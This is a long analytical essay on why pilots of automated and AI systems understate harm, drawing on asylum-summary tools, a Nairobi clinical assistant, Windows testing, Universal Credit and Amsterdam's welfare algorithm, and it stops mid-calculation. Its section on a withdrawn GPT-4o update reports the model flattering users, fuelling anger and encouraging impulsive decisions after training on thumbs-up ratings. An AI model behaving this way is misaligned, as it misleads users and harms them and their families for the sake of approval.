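People who claim asylum in Britain explain in an interview why they can't safely go home. A caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, uses the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, to help decide whether the applicant can stay. In 2024 the Home Office tested two AI tools to save caseworkers time. One summarises the transcript, and the other finds and summarises the government's own information about the applicant's country.

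The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both pilots. Each took place in two decision-making units, which the department picked because they were available. The evaluation warns that these units may not be typical of the others.

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
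| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The evaluation leaves out caseworkers' answers to the second survey about the summary tool because so few responded, so its survey findings on that tool come from 26 people. Of these, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

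Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Even so, six of the 26 users who responded (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. Critics have since quoted the 23% as a finding about caseworkers in general, but another 34 caseworkers in the first round didn't answer. The share with doubts among all 60 could be anywhere from 10%, if all 34 trusted the summaries, to 67%, if none did.

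The evaluation describes surveys and interviews with caseworkers but none with applicants. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the digital-rights campaigners Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office has said it will not tell people that it uses AI in their cases, so applicants could hardly have commented on the tools.

Caseworkers can say whether a summary saves time, but they are less able to judge whether it is accurate, because they can check only by going back to the transcript, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save. The pilot summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers came to the house twice and beat her brother the second time, and the summary mentions only one visit. The caseworker may notice nothing wrong, or may decide that she is contradicting herself when she brings up the second visit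 later. The applicant, who is the one who might be sent back, would spot the omission at once.

The caseworkers who gave interviews said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can't always tell what has influenced them.

The best evidence in the tools' favour comes not from caseworkers' opinions but from reviewers, who rechecked a sample of decisions with the department's standard quality-assurance system. About the same proportion held up whether or not the caseworker had used AI, and the reviewers linked none of the faults they found in the summary pilot to the tool. Outcomes for the most common nationality were also similar in both groups.

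But the check could have missed a real problem. The evaluation doesn't give the size of the sample, and it says the pilots were too small to test whether outcomes differed for every kind of applicant. Suppose the reviewers had rechecked every logged case in the summary pilot and found one decision in ten faulty in both groups. With only 95 cases in the comparison group, the true fault rate could have been about seven percentage points higher with the tool than without it. The check also covered only decisions made after specialists had removed the worst summaries.

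### After the asylum pilots

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools closely afterwards. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for both tools to be suspended, the search tool went to all caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group. The briefing describes a feedback inbox as the only means of oversight and reports that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the original documents. To learn about errors, the Home Office therefore relied mainly on caseworkers choosing to write in.

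The Home Office did check some summaries itself. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that error rates in the samples were higher than in the pilot. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed, or 22%. Chance alone would not explain that result if the true rate were still the pilot's 9%. However, the Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, so they may have applied a stricter standard than the pilot's specialists did.

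The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy. It also says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The independent inspector of borders and immigration previously found that the effectiveness and reliability of one tool "were varied", and has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

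In March 2026 Open Rights Group published an 84-page legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they think that not telling asylum applicants about the AI tools is likely to be unlawful, and that fairness requires the Home Office to show applicants the tools' summaries. They also warn that caseworkers who read a summary instead of the full evidence may overlook something the law requires them to consider. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, and a court may disagree.

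The barristers argue for disclosure partly because an applicant is "well-placed to correct" a summary of their own interview. Applicants also have a motive to dispute accurate summaries, but checking the transcript would settle most arguments. A bigger obstacle is that going through a summary with an applicant and an interpreter could easily take longer than the 23 minutes the tool saves. The Home Office could avoid most of that extra work by doing this with a random sample of a few hundred applicants, which would give it an error rate that didn't depend on busy caseworkers noticing mistakes.

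### Guessing what claimants think

Researchers in Germany and France tested how well people can put themselves in benefit claimants' place, which officials might hope to do instead of asking claimants. They ran three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes the method. Participants chose between a long wait, such as eight weeks, for a human administrator's decision and a faster decision by AI with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim. They answered either for themselves or as they thought the other group would, with people on benefits answering for people who weren't, and vice versa.

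People on benefits were more reluctant than others to accept the AI, and people not on benefits consistently overestimated how far recipients would trust it. The overestimate persisted in the British survey even though the researchers paid a bonus for accurate guesses, so carelessness probably wasn't the cause. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly.

The people guessing were members of the public, and a caseworker who talks to claimants every day may do better. The survey also measured attitudes to an imagined choice, and someone who distrusts a tool may never be harmed by it. The survey still undermines the idea that a board can decide on claimants' behalf how many extra mistakes are worth a shorter wait. If the members of the benefits board have never claimed housing support, they are likely to overestimate how many mistakes claimants would accept.

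### What clinicians in Nairobi thought, and what others found

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years' training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda gave these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to comment on their notes during a visit. With the first version they had to press a button to ask for advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

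Between them, Penda, OpenAI and outside researchers have judged the tool in at least six ways.

| Version | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Clinicians, who rated 31% of its responses | 99.5% of ratings positive |
| First | Penda's quality team, in an audit of 100 cases | No unsafe advice |
| First | A panel of physicians, in a review of 1,469 cases | Potentially harmful advice in 7.8% |
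| Second | 36 clinicians, in an anonymous survey | All said it improved care |
| Second | Physicians who didn't know which visits had used it | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Second | Researchers who phoned patients during a randomised trial | No significant difference in treatment failures |

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports the clinicians' ratings of the first version, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's review. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases, most often an unsuitable drug. In 67 of those cases, at least part of the advice ended up in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians acted on 58% of the potentially harmful advice, but on only 22% of the advice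 that could have made their own plan safer. An operator who finds a bad suggestion convincing will follow it and give it a positive rating.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A long response can contain several good suggestions and one bad one, and the panel rated 86% of the responses helpful. It also reviewed only the most detailed type of response, which accounted for about 15% of use. The researchers later re-examined the 37 cases the panel had marked as major concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Often the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had been harmed.

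Penda's own audit is harder to reconcile with the panel's review. One of the 100 cases had too little information to assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, auditors checking the other 99 would find none about once in 3,000 times. If they counted only what the panel called major concerns (2.5% of cases), they would find none about 8% of the time. The quality team probably had a higher threshold for calling advice unsafe. Neither threshold is obviously wrong, but people who run a pilot and report "no unsafe advice" should state which one they used.

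For the second version, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to the two groups. A panel of 108 physicians, who weren't told that the study was about AI, rated the notes from a random sample. The results imply that treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians, but they could not have deliberately favoured the tool because they didn't know which visits had involved it.

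Over the same period, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about the others. The reports and the ratings measure different things, since most treatment errors harm nobody and the physicians counted some fairly minor ones. But a board with only the 12 reports could not have noticed that errors had fallen by seven or eight percentage points, or a rise of the same size.

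Penda's patients, unlike the housing claimants, can go elsewhere, but whether they did was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients whom physicians judged to have received an inappropriate drug were less likely to go to another clinic or pharmacy afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of the rest). Korom and colleagues suggest that these patients felt they had got what they needed. A patient with a cold who hopes for antibiotics may well leave satisfied if the clinician prescribes them.

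Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and got answers from fewer than four in ten. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the same clinics from April to July 2025 that followed up patients more thoroughly. Research assistants who didn't work for Penda phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit. They kept trying until they got through, and lost touch with only 90 of about 9,700 patients.

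In the trial, a treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered from a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, failure was slightly less likely with the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. Reviewers attributed none of the hospital stays or deaths to the AI. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

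The clinicians who unanimously said the tool improved their care were therefore right at least in that they wrote better notes and made fewer errors, as judged by physicians with no stake in the answer. It is still unknown whether more of their patients got well, and the clinicians couldn't have known, because most patients don't come back to report.

### How Windows testers' warnings went astray

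Enthusiasts have an advantage over caseworkers as a source of feedback, because they use the product themselves and it can harm them. Microsoft's Windows Insider program has hundreds of thousands of them. They install unfinished versions of Windows by choice and report problems through the Feedback Hub app.

On 2 October 2018 Microsoft released a Windows update that deleted some users' files. Some people had moved a folder such as Documents to another drive but left files in the old folder. After an earlier update, users had complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft added code to remove them. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that this code, together with another change, deleted the old folders even when they still had files in them.

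Microsoft had started carefully by offering the new version only to people who clicked "check for updates", and it stopped the rollout after two days. It said that reports of actual data loss amounted to one in 10,000 installations. The true rate may have been higher, because two days is not long enough for everyone to open their old photo folders and notice and report missing files.

Insiders had reported the problem months before the release, but according to Fortune (2018), nobody flagged it because it seemed to affect only a few users. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would have affected 30 of 300,000 testers. If one in ten of those 30 had written in, Microsoft would have received three reports.

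Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* gives a fuller explanation, based on unnamed sources. Engineers saw the reports but mistook them for reports of a bug they already knew about. For two years, a few testers a month had written that an update had deleted their files, when Windows had actually signed them in to a temporary account with an empty Documents folder. Their files were safe in their usual account, and Microsoft had added a message to tell them so. Testers who really did lose their files described the problem in the same words.

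Microsoft's accounts don't explain why it missed the warnings, so this version remains unconfirmed. It is plausible, though, and fits the small number of reports, since three odd ones are easy to mistake for a familiar problem. The testers had completed every step from harm to record that was up to them. The process failed at the last step, where someone has to understand what the reports mean.

A week after the release, Microsoft added a field to the Feedback Hub where testers can say how serious a problem is, which should help rare, serious bugs stand out from common, trivial ones. It might not have helped in this case, because someone who wrongly believes that all their files are gone will also choose the highest rating. Microsoft could have told the two bugs apart by asking each tester to look in the old folder or by examining a few of their computers.

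When Microsoft resumed the rollout in November, its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) set out the company's wider approach. One of its main measures of quality was the number of customers who called or messaged for help, which had fallen steadily for three years. That number can keep falling while a handful of people lose everything, and Microsoft conceded that the trend doesn't matter to someone who has a problem. It said it was still looking for better ways to detect serious but rare faults.

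Microsoft also collects technical data from users' computers, such as how long they take to connect to Wi-Fi. This data would probably not have revealed the deletions, because the computer would have recorded the clean-up as successful. In *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (2019), Liles and Mauceri, who worked on Windows data, wrote that the company was investing more in customer feedback to find gaps in its technical measures, and was developing software to identify problems earlier from what people write.

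### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

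Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the model. For this update, the results were good. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

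A few of OpenAI's expert testers, employees who spend long periods talking to a new model before its release, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. The company gave more weight to users' clear approval than to these testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The mistake was understandable, because experts' hunches are often wrong and a company that ignored its users would make worse products. But the users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training this version, then used the same kind of rating to test the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people.

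Users also rate answers straight away. If someone is furious with his boss and ChatGPT agrees that he should resign tonight, he may give the answer a thumbs up. He will learn whether the advice was good only when the rent is due, and by then he is unlikely to change his rating. His family may suffer from the advice too, and nobody asked them. The case shows that a test of users' reactions can miss a serious fault, but not how much damage the fault did, because OpenAI's account doesn't include how many people were harmed.

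OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and comment directly. These users could explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs down. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot presumably like chatbots more than most, so they may be slow to notice when one is too agreeable.

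The Windows testers and ChatGPT's users could all leave, and they could easily complain. Yet Microsoft misread accurate reports from its volunteers, and OpenAI received sincere approval of a model that was bad for people. People's inability to refuse, the cause given in premise 2, is therefore not the only thing that can make a safety record too favourable. Part of the problem would occur even in a pilot made up entirely of willing users, and letting the housing claimants opt out would not by itself give the benefits agency an accurate log.

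Freedom to leave and complain may matter more after a pilot than during it. Both companies' mistakes came to light within days of the wider release, when many more people could notice them and complain publicly. An asylum applicant doesn't know that a summary exists, so if it leaves out the night the soldiers came back, she can't report the omission, no matter how many other applicants' summaries have similar omissions.

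## When the first users differ from later ones

Premise 3 is that the system harms its first users in different ways, or at a different rate, from later ones. If this is true, even a complete log of the harms in a pilot can mislead the board, because it shows how often the system hurt its first users, while the board has to decide about the next 20,000 people.

### What first users need to have in common with later ones

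For safety, the pilot group has to resemble later users in whatever makes harm more or less likely, which may be something nobody thought to record. People often call a sample representative if it matches the population in age, sex and region, but such a sample can still differ from later users in ways that affect their risk.

Suppose the invented benefits assistant mistakes a fortnightly wage for a weekly one on half of all fortnightly payslips. If 4% of claimants at the pilot office are paid fortnightly, it harms 2% of them. If 16% are paid fortnightly elsewhere, it will harm 8% there. Based on the pilot, the board would expect 400 of the next 20,000 claimants to be harmed, but the actual number would be 1,600. The estimate would be four times too low even if the pilot claimants matched the rest of the country exactly in age, sex and income.

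The overall harm rate is the sum, across all groups of users, of:

share of users in the group × harm rate in the group

A pilot can mislead if the mix of users changes later or if the rate of harm within each group does. If only the mix changes, the board can reweight the pilot's results, provided it knows which groups matter and tested the system on each of them. Reweighting can't account for people the pilot left out, or for a claimant's risk being higher in a busy office than in a quiet one.

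### Universal Credit and the simplest claims

Universal Credit merged six British benefits for working-age people, including help with rent, into one monthly payment. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026) reports that almost a million people should have been receiving it by early 2014, but fewer than 5,000 were. The vast majority of recipients were single, unemployed, childless men under 25 who neither owned a home nor got help with rent.

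The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had serious trouble with its software, so it accepted only the simplest claims. Its entry rules excluded people who were pregnant, homeless, self-employed, studying or caring for a disabled relative, as well as anyone without a bank account.

The department compared nearly 6,000 of these claimants with similar people who claimed the old unemployment benefit in similar areas, to see whether the new benefit helped people into work. DWP's *Estimating the early labour market impacts of Universal Credit* (2015) estimated the gain at 5 percentage points. An outside reviewer, Rebecca Riley of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, found the work careful. But she warned, and the department accepted, that the result might not hold for Universal Credit as a whole because it came from one kind of claimant in a few offices at an early stage.

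Ten months later, DWP published an update under the same title, *Estimating the Early Labour Market Impacts of Universal Credit* (2015). It covered ten offices and described the eligible group as a "non-representative" subset of unemployed claimants. In its second review, the institute added that fewer than half the people in the pilot offices who looked eligible had claimed Universal Credit. Those who did may have had better job prospects to begin with, which would make the benefit look more effective than it was.

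| Claimants | When they claimed | Extra share who had worked | Time since claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no children, 4 offices | July 2013–April 2014 | 5 points | 4 months |
| Single, no children, 10 offices | July 2013–September 2014 | 8 points (71% v 63%) | 9 months |
| Single, no children, later study | 2018 | 2 points | 6 months |
| Single parents | January–April 2018 | 5 points | 6 months |

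The gain for single people without children looks much smaller in the later study, which Timmins cites. The department had changed its methods and its software by then, so the makeup of the pilot group may explain only part of the drop.

A benefit tested on easy cases can still raise employment more among harder ones, as Universal Credit did among single parents. DWP's *Estimating the employment impact of Universal Credit among single parents* (2024) compared 17,800 claims for Universal Credit with 10,300 for the old benefits, and found a bigger gain in employment than for single people without children. The department had expected this because Universal Credit requires single parents to look for work once their youngest child turns three, instead of five, and because single parents tend to respond more to financial incentives.

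DWP's *Universal Credit Pathfinder evaluation* (2014) surveyed 901 early claimants and found that a large majority were keeping up with their bills. But very few had housing costs, so the pilot barely tested what happens when rent falls due before the benefit arrives. Among those who did rent, 12% were in arrears by the third interview, compared with 7% of similar people on the old benefit, but there were so few of them that the gap was easy to dismiss.

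From 2016 the department opened Universal Credit to all kinds of new claimants, a few offices at a time. New claimants were meant to wait six weeks for their first payment, but often waited longer. In 2017 the advice charity Citizens Advice reported that waits of 10 or even 12 weeks were "not unusual", and the department admitted that it paid only 80% of claims in full and on time. Rent arrears rose and some tenants lost their homes. Harder cases were one reason, but the government had also added one of the six weeks purely to save money, and benefit cuts from 2015 were starting to take effect.

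The department still had a good reason to begin with simple claims. If the early software had failed on a family with three children, the family could have lost its rent money, while a young man living with his parents would probably have managed. Timmins credits the programme's later success partly to its slow expansion from single people to couples and then to couples with children, with thorough testing at each step. That approach is sound as long as the board treats each new group as a new pilot, because results from single young men are very weak evidence of whether parents will be able to pay the rent.

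### Women in early drug trials

In 1977 the FDA advised drug companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of Phase I and early Phase II trials, except for drugs that treated life-threatening diseases. It wanted to protect unborn children after the thalidomide disaster. The agency reversed the policy in 1993.

In 2001 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the market for safety reasons since the start of 1997. Eight of them posed greater health risks to women than to men. This supports premise 3 less strongly than it first appears to, because the reason for four of the eight may simply be that doctors prescribed them to more women. Both sexes widely used the other four, including the allergy drug terfenadine, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance to which women are more prone.

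The audit doesn't prove that keeping women out of early trials caused the harm. Women took part in later trials, and a second audit that year found that they made up about half the participants in the studies behind recent drug applications, though only 22% in the earliest safety studies. Even a Phase I trial of 50 women would probably have missed a rare heart problem. The better-supported lesson is that a drug can be riskier for one sex than the other, and that a trial has to be large enough to compare men and women to detect the difference.

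### Places that go first

A pilot can enrol typical people but still take place somewhere untypical. Showing this requires reliable measurements of the same program at many sites. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses such data from a program in which the American company Opower sent households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', along with tips for saving energy. Power companies ran the program as randomised trials at 111 sites, with 8.6 million households in total.

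Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the later ones. He adjusted for differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating, in two standard ways. One predicted 1.67% and the other 1.92%, so the second adjustment made the forecast worse. In a national program, these predictions would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

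The early sites did better partly because power companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more. Companies also tended to start with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save. Starting where a program works best makes the first results a poor guide to later ones, though it is sensible when money is short, and Allcott doesn't accuse anyone of trickery.

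A smaller benefit from Opower's letters does little harm, but Allcott also describes a case where patients' lives were at stake. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the main artery in the neck. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates among their patients. They found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. A broader study then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

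Testing a program in hand-picked places can underestimate its average effect. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites research on a federal reading program whose average effect was smaller in hand-picked school districts than in all the districts that received funding. An innovative district may already have good reading lessons, which leaves a new program less to improve.

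*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that a randomised experiment can give the right answer for its own sites, and that the error arises only when someone applies that answer elsewhere. A pilot's results therefore won't reveal the error. The benefits agency chose an office with a keen manager, who probably trains staff well and has them ring claimants back. Checking all 1,000 files there would not show what would happen at an office where half the posts are vacant.

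Drawing several offices at random would be fairer to the other thirty-nine. If the agency can include only two or three, it may do better to choose offices that differ in staffing and in the kinds of claims they handle, since a random draw of two could easily miss the struggling ones. The worst approach is to choose the offices where success looks most likely. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) tested different ways of choosing sites for a migrant program in Bangladesh. The site with the highest predicted benefit was so unusual that an experiment there would have revealed little about the other sites.

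### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, city staff check the application for mistakes and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the initial screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

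The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and documents, and the city ran further tests at the newsroom's request. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, which did not include sex or ethnic background. It gave every application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

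The city first tried Smart Check without consequences for anyone, running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts recheck those it flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as Western nationals. The staff who had been sorting applications were instead more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed slightly easier on foreigners.

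Whether the model was unfair to foreigners depended on how one counted:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable for a safety test, because the measure counts the people who would be harmed.

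The city then corrected the model by changing how much weight each group's past cases carried in training. On the test data, the corrected model showed almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

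The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports (the register gives April to July). Smart Check now sorted every new application, and a flag could lead to a real investigation. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something barely changed from when staff did the sorting. In late November the city announced it was shelving the system.

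Part of the trouble came from the training data. The model had learned from past investigations, and more than half of those cases had deserved one, because staff had already picked out the suspicious applications. In ordinary work, staff flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of those that don't. It will perform very differently on the two groups:

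| Per 1,000 applications | Half deserve investigation | 7% deserve investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 56 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 186 |
| Flags that are wrong | 20% | 77% |

The model in this example is equally good at telling cases apart in both columns. It wrongly flags more people in the second because that column has more innocent people. Amsterdam could have reduced these errors by raising the score needed for a flag. But that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause. The correction may have fitted the earlier applicants too closely. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only three months of applications.

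The city also replaced the staff's sorting completely with Smart Check, so nobody could tell how the old method would have treated the same applicants. If the city had left a random half of the applications with staff, it could have seen whether women fared worse under Smart Check than before, or about as badly.

Smart Check is good evidence for premise 3. The first test used real, fairly recent applications from the same city, but the corrected model still wrongly flagged different people in live use. The pilot also worked as it should. The city measured errors by having people check the flags, without waiting for complaints, and stopped when the results were bad. Still, women with nothing to hide faced extra investigations for a summer so that the city could test the model.

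### Supervision that hides faults

Conditions also change when an organisation watches a pilot more closely than it will watch the finished system. In November 2014 DWP began testing a rebuilt version of Universal Credit in Sutton, in south London. According to Timmins, more than 100 people monitored the first 24 claimants and the software. This was good for the claimants, but it meant DWP could not learn from the test how often payments would go wrong under ordinary staffing.

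When several AI agents work together, close supervision can also hide their failures to coordinate, as Reid and colleagues note.

Suppose the benefits assistant gets 10% of payments wrong. During the pilot, caseworkers have time to read every draft and catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of claimants receive a wrong payment. After the expansion, the software is the same, but each caseworker has three times as many drafts to check and catches 30% of the mistakes, so 7% of claimants receive a wrong payment.

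The agency could anticipate this by logging both the mistakes that caseworkers corrected and those that reached claimants. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists did something similar by recording the 9% of summaries they removed. The agency could also run the last few weeks of the pilot with the staffing it plans to have later, while auditors check the payments and repair any damage quickly.

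Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in simulated tests by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles real use. A board could do the same with the failure rate from a closely supervised pilot. The factor would be little more than a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming that supervision made no difference.

### Which way the error runs

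Simple claims, skilled surgeons and attentive caseworkers all tend to make a system look safer than it will be for everyone else.

A fragile first group, such as claimants without savings, could instead make harm look greater than it would be for later users. Companies often test new cancer drugs first on patients whose disease no longer responds to treatment, and these patients may cope worse with side effects than the healthier people who take the drug later. This did not clearly happen in any of the pilots described here, so the possibility rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

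Fragility would have to be extreme to make up for many missing reports. If *h₁* is the harm rate among first users, *h₂* the rate among later users and *r* the reporting rate in the pilot, the log overstates the later danger only when:

h₁ × r > h₂, or h₁ ÷ h₂ > 1 ÷ r

| Reporting rate in the pilot | First users must suffer harm more than |
|---|---|
| 16% | 6.25 times as often as later users |
| 50% | 2 times as often |
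| 80% | 1.25 times as often |

The 16% figure comes from the earlier example of claimants who fail to notice, suspect or report a mistake. At that rate, a pilot in the country's poorest district would probably still make the assistant look too safe. But if the agency audited every file and found nearly all the harm, the same pilot could make the assistant look too dangerous. The board might then scrap a tool that would have worked well for most claimants, who would keep waiting for their decisions.

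## From harm reports to the decision to expand

Premise 4 is that those who decide on expansion rely on the uncorrected record. With some plausible figures, this leads a board to approve a system that harms three times as many people as the board meant to allow. With others, the record overstates the danger or happens to be accurate.

### One assistant, three pilots

The reported harm rate in a pilot is the sum, across all groups taking part, of:

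share of the pilot × harm rate × reporting rate

The board needs the harm rate among later users. That calculation uses each group's share of later users instead of its share of pilot users. It leaves out the reporting rate because unreported harms still hurt people.

Suppose the benefits agency's claimants fall into two groups. People in group A have irregular wages and little time to chase mistakes. The assistant harms 4% of them, and 10% of those harmed report it. People in group B have steady wages. The assistant harms 1% of them, and 60% of those harmed report it. Later users will be 20% group A and 80% group B, so the rate the board cares about is:

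0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%

This time the agency's gate allows expansion if the reported rate is below 0.5%. The result depends on which 1,000 people the agency picks.

| People in the pilot | Harmed | Expected reports | Reported rate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from group A | 40 | 4 | 0.4% | Passes |
| 1,000 from group B | 10 | 6 | 0.6% | Fails |
| 200 from A, 800 from B | 16 | 5.6 | 0.56% | Fails |

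The assistant passes only in the pilot where it harms the most people. The representative pilot leads to the right decision, but its reported rate is still about a third of the true rate. If the agency had set the gate at 0.7%, the assistant would have passed in all three pilots.

These are expected numbers, and with so few reports the actual count could differ a lot by chance. A pilot of 1,000 people passes if it produces four reports or fewer, which would happen about 63% of the time with group A, 34% with the representative mix and 29% with group B. In a pilot of 10,000 people, the assistant would pass about 93% of the time with group A and 8% with group B. A bigger pilot greatly reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the bias from testing only on group A, so an agency that does this becomes more likely to make the wrong decision.

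A board may already have allowed for unreported harms when it set the gate. About 35% of harms in the representative pilot get reported, so a board that knew this and could accept harm to 1.4% of claimants would sensibly limit reported harms to 0.5% of claimants. That limit is far too lenient for a pilot on group A, where only 10% of harms get reported.

### When the record is right or too gloomy

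Changing the assumptions can shrink, remove or reverse the error. The harm rate among later users is 1.6% in every row of this table.

| Assumption | Reported by a pilot on A | Reported by a pilot on B | Reported by a representative pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.56% |
| Both groups report 60% of harms | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.96% |
| Group A reports 40% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
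| Group A reports 60%, group B 10% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.56% |
| The assistant harms 1.6% of each group | 0.16% | 0.96% | 0.8% |
| Both groups report everything | 4% | 1% | 1.6% |

If group A reports 40% of its harms, a pilot on A gives the right answer because the extra harm in the group makes up for the missing reports, though nobody could tell this from the log. If A reports more than 40%, the pilot makes the assistant look more dangerous than it is. A pilot on group B can't overstate the danger, because even a complete log would show a harm rate of only 1%.

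The fourth row reverses premise 2, so captive people report more harm than others. A pilot on group A then overstates the danger by half, and testing on comfortable people who don't bother to report mistakes becomes the misleading choice. The argument about captive users therefore depends on whether they report less than others, which few organisations measure.

### Reading an empty log

Many pilots end without a single report of serious harm. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for judging how reassuring that is. If a system harms a share *p* of people, the chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest harm rate that would still produce an empty record 5% of the time is the solution of:

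(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

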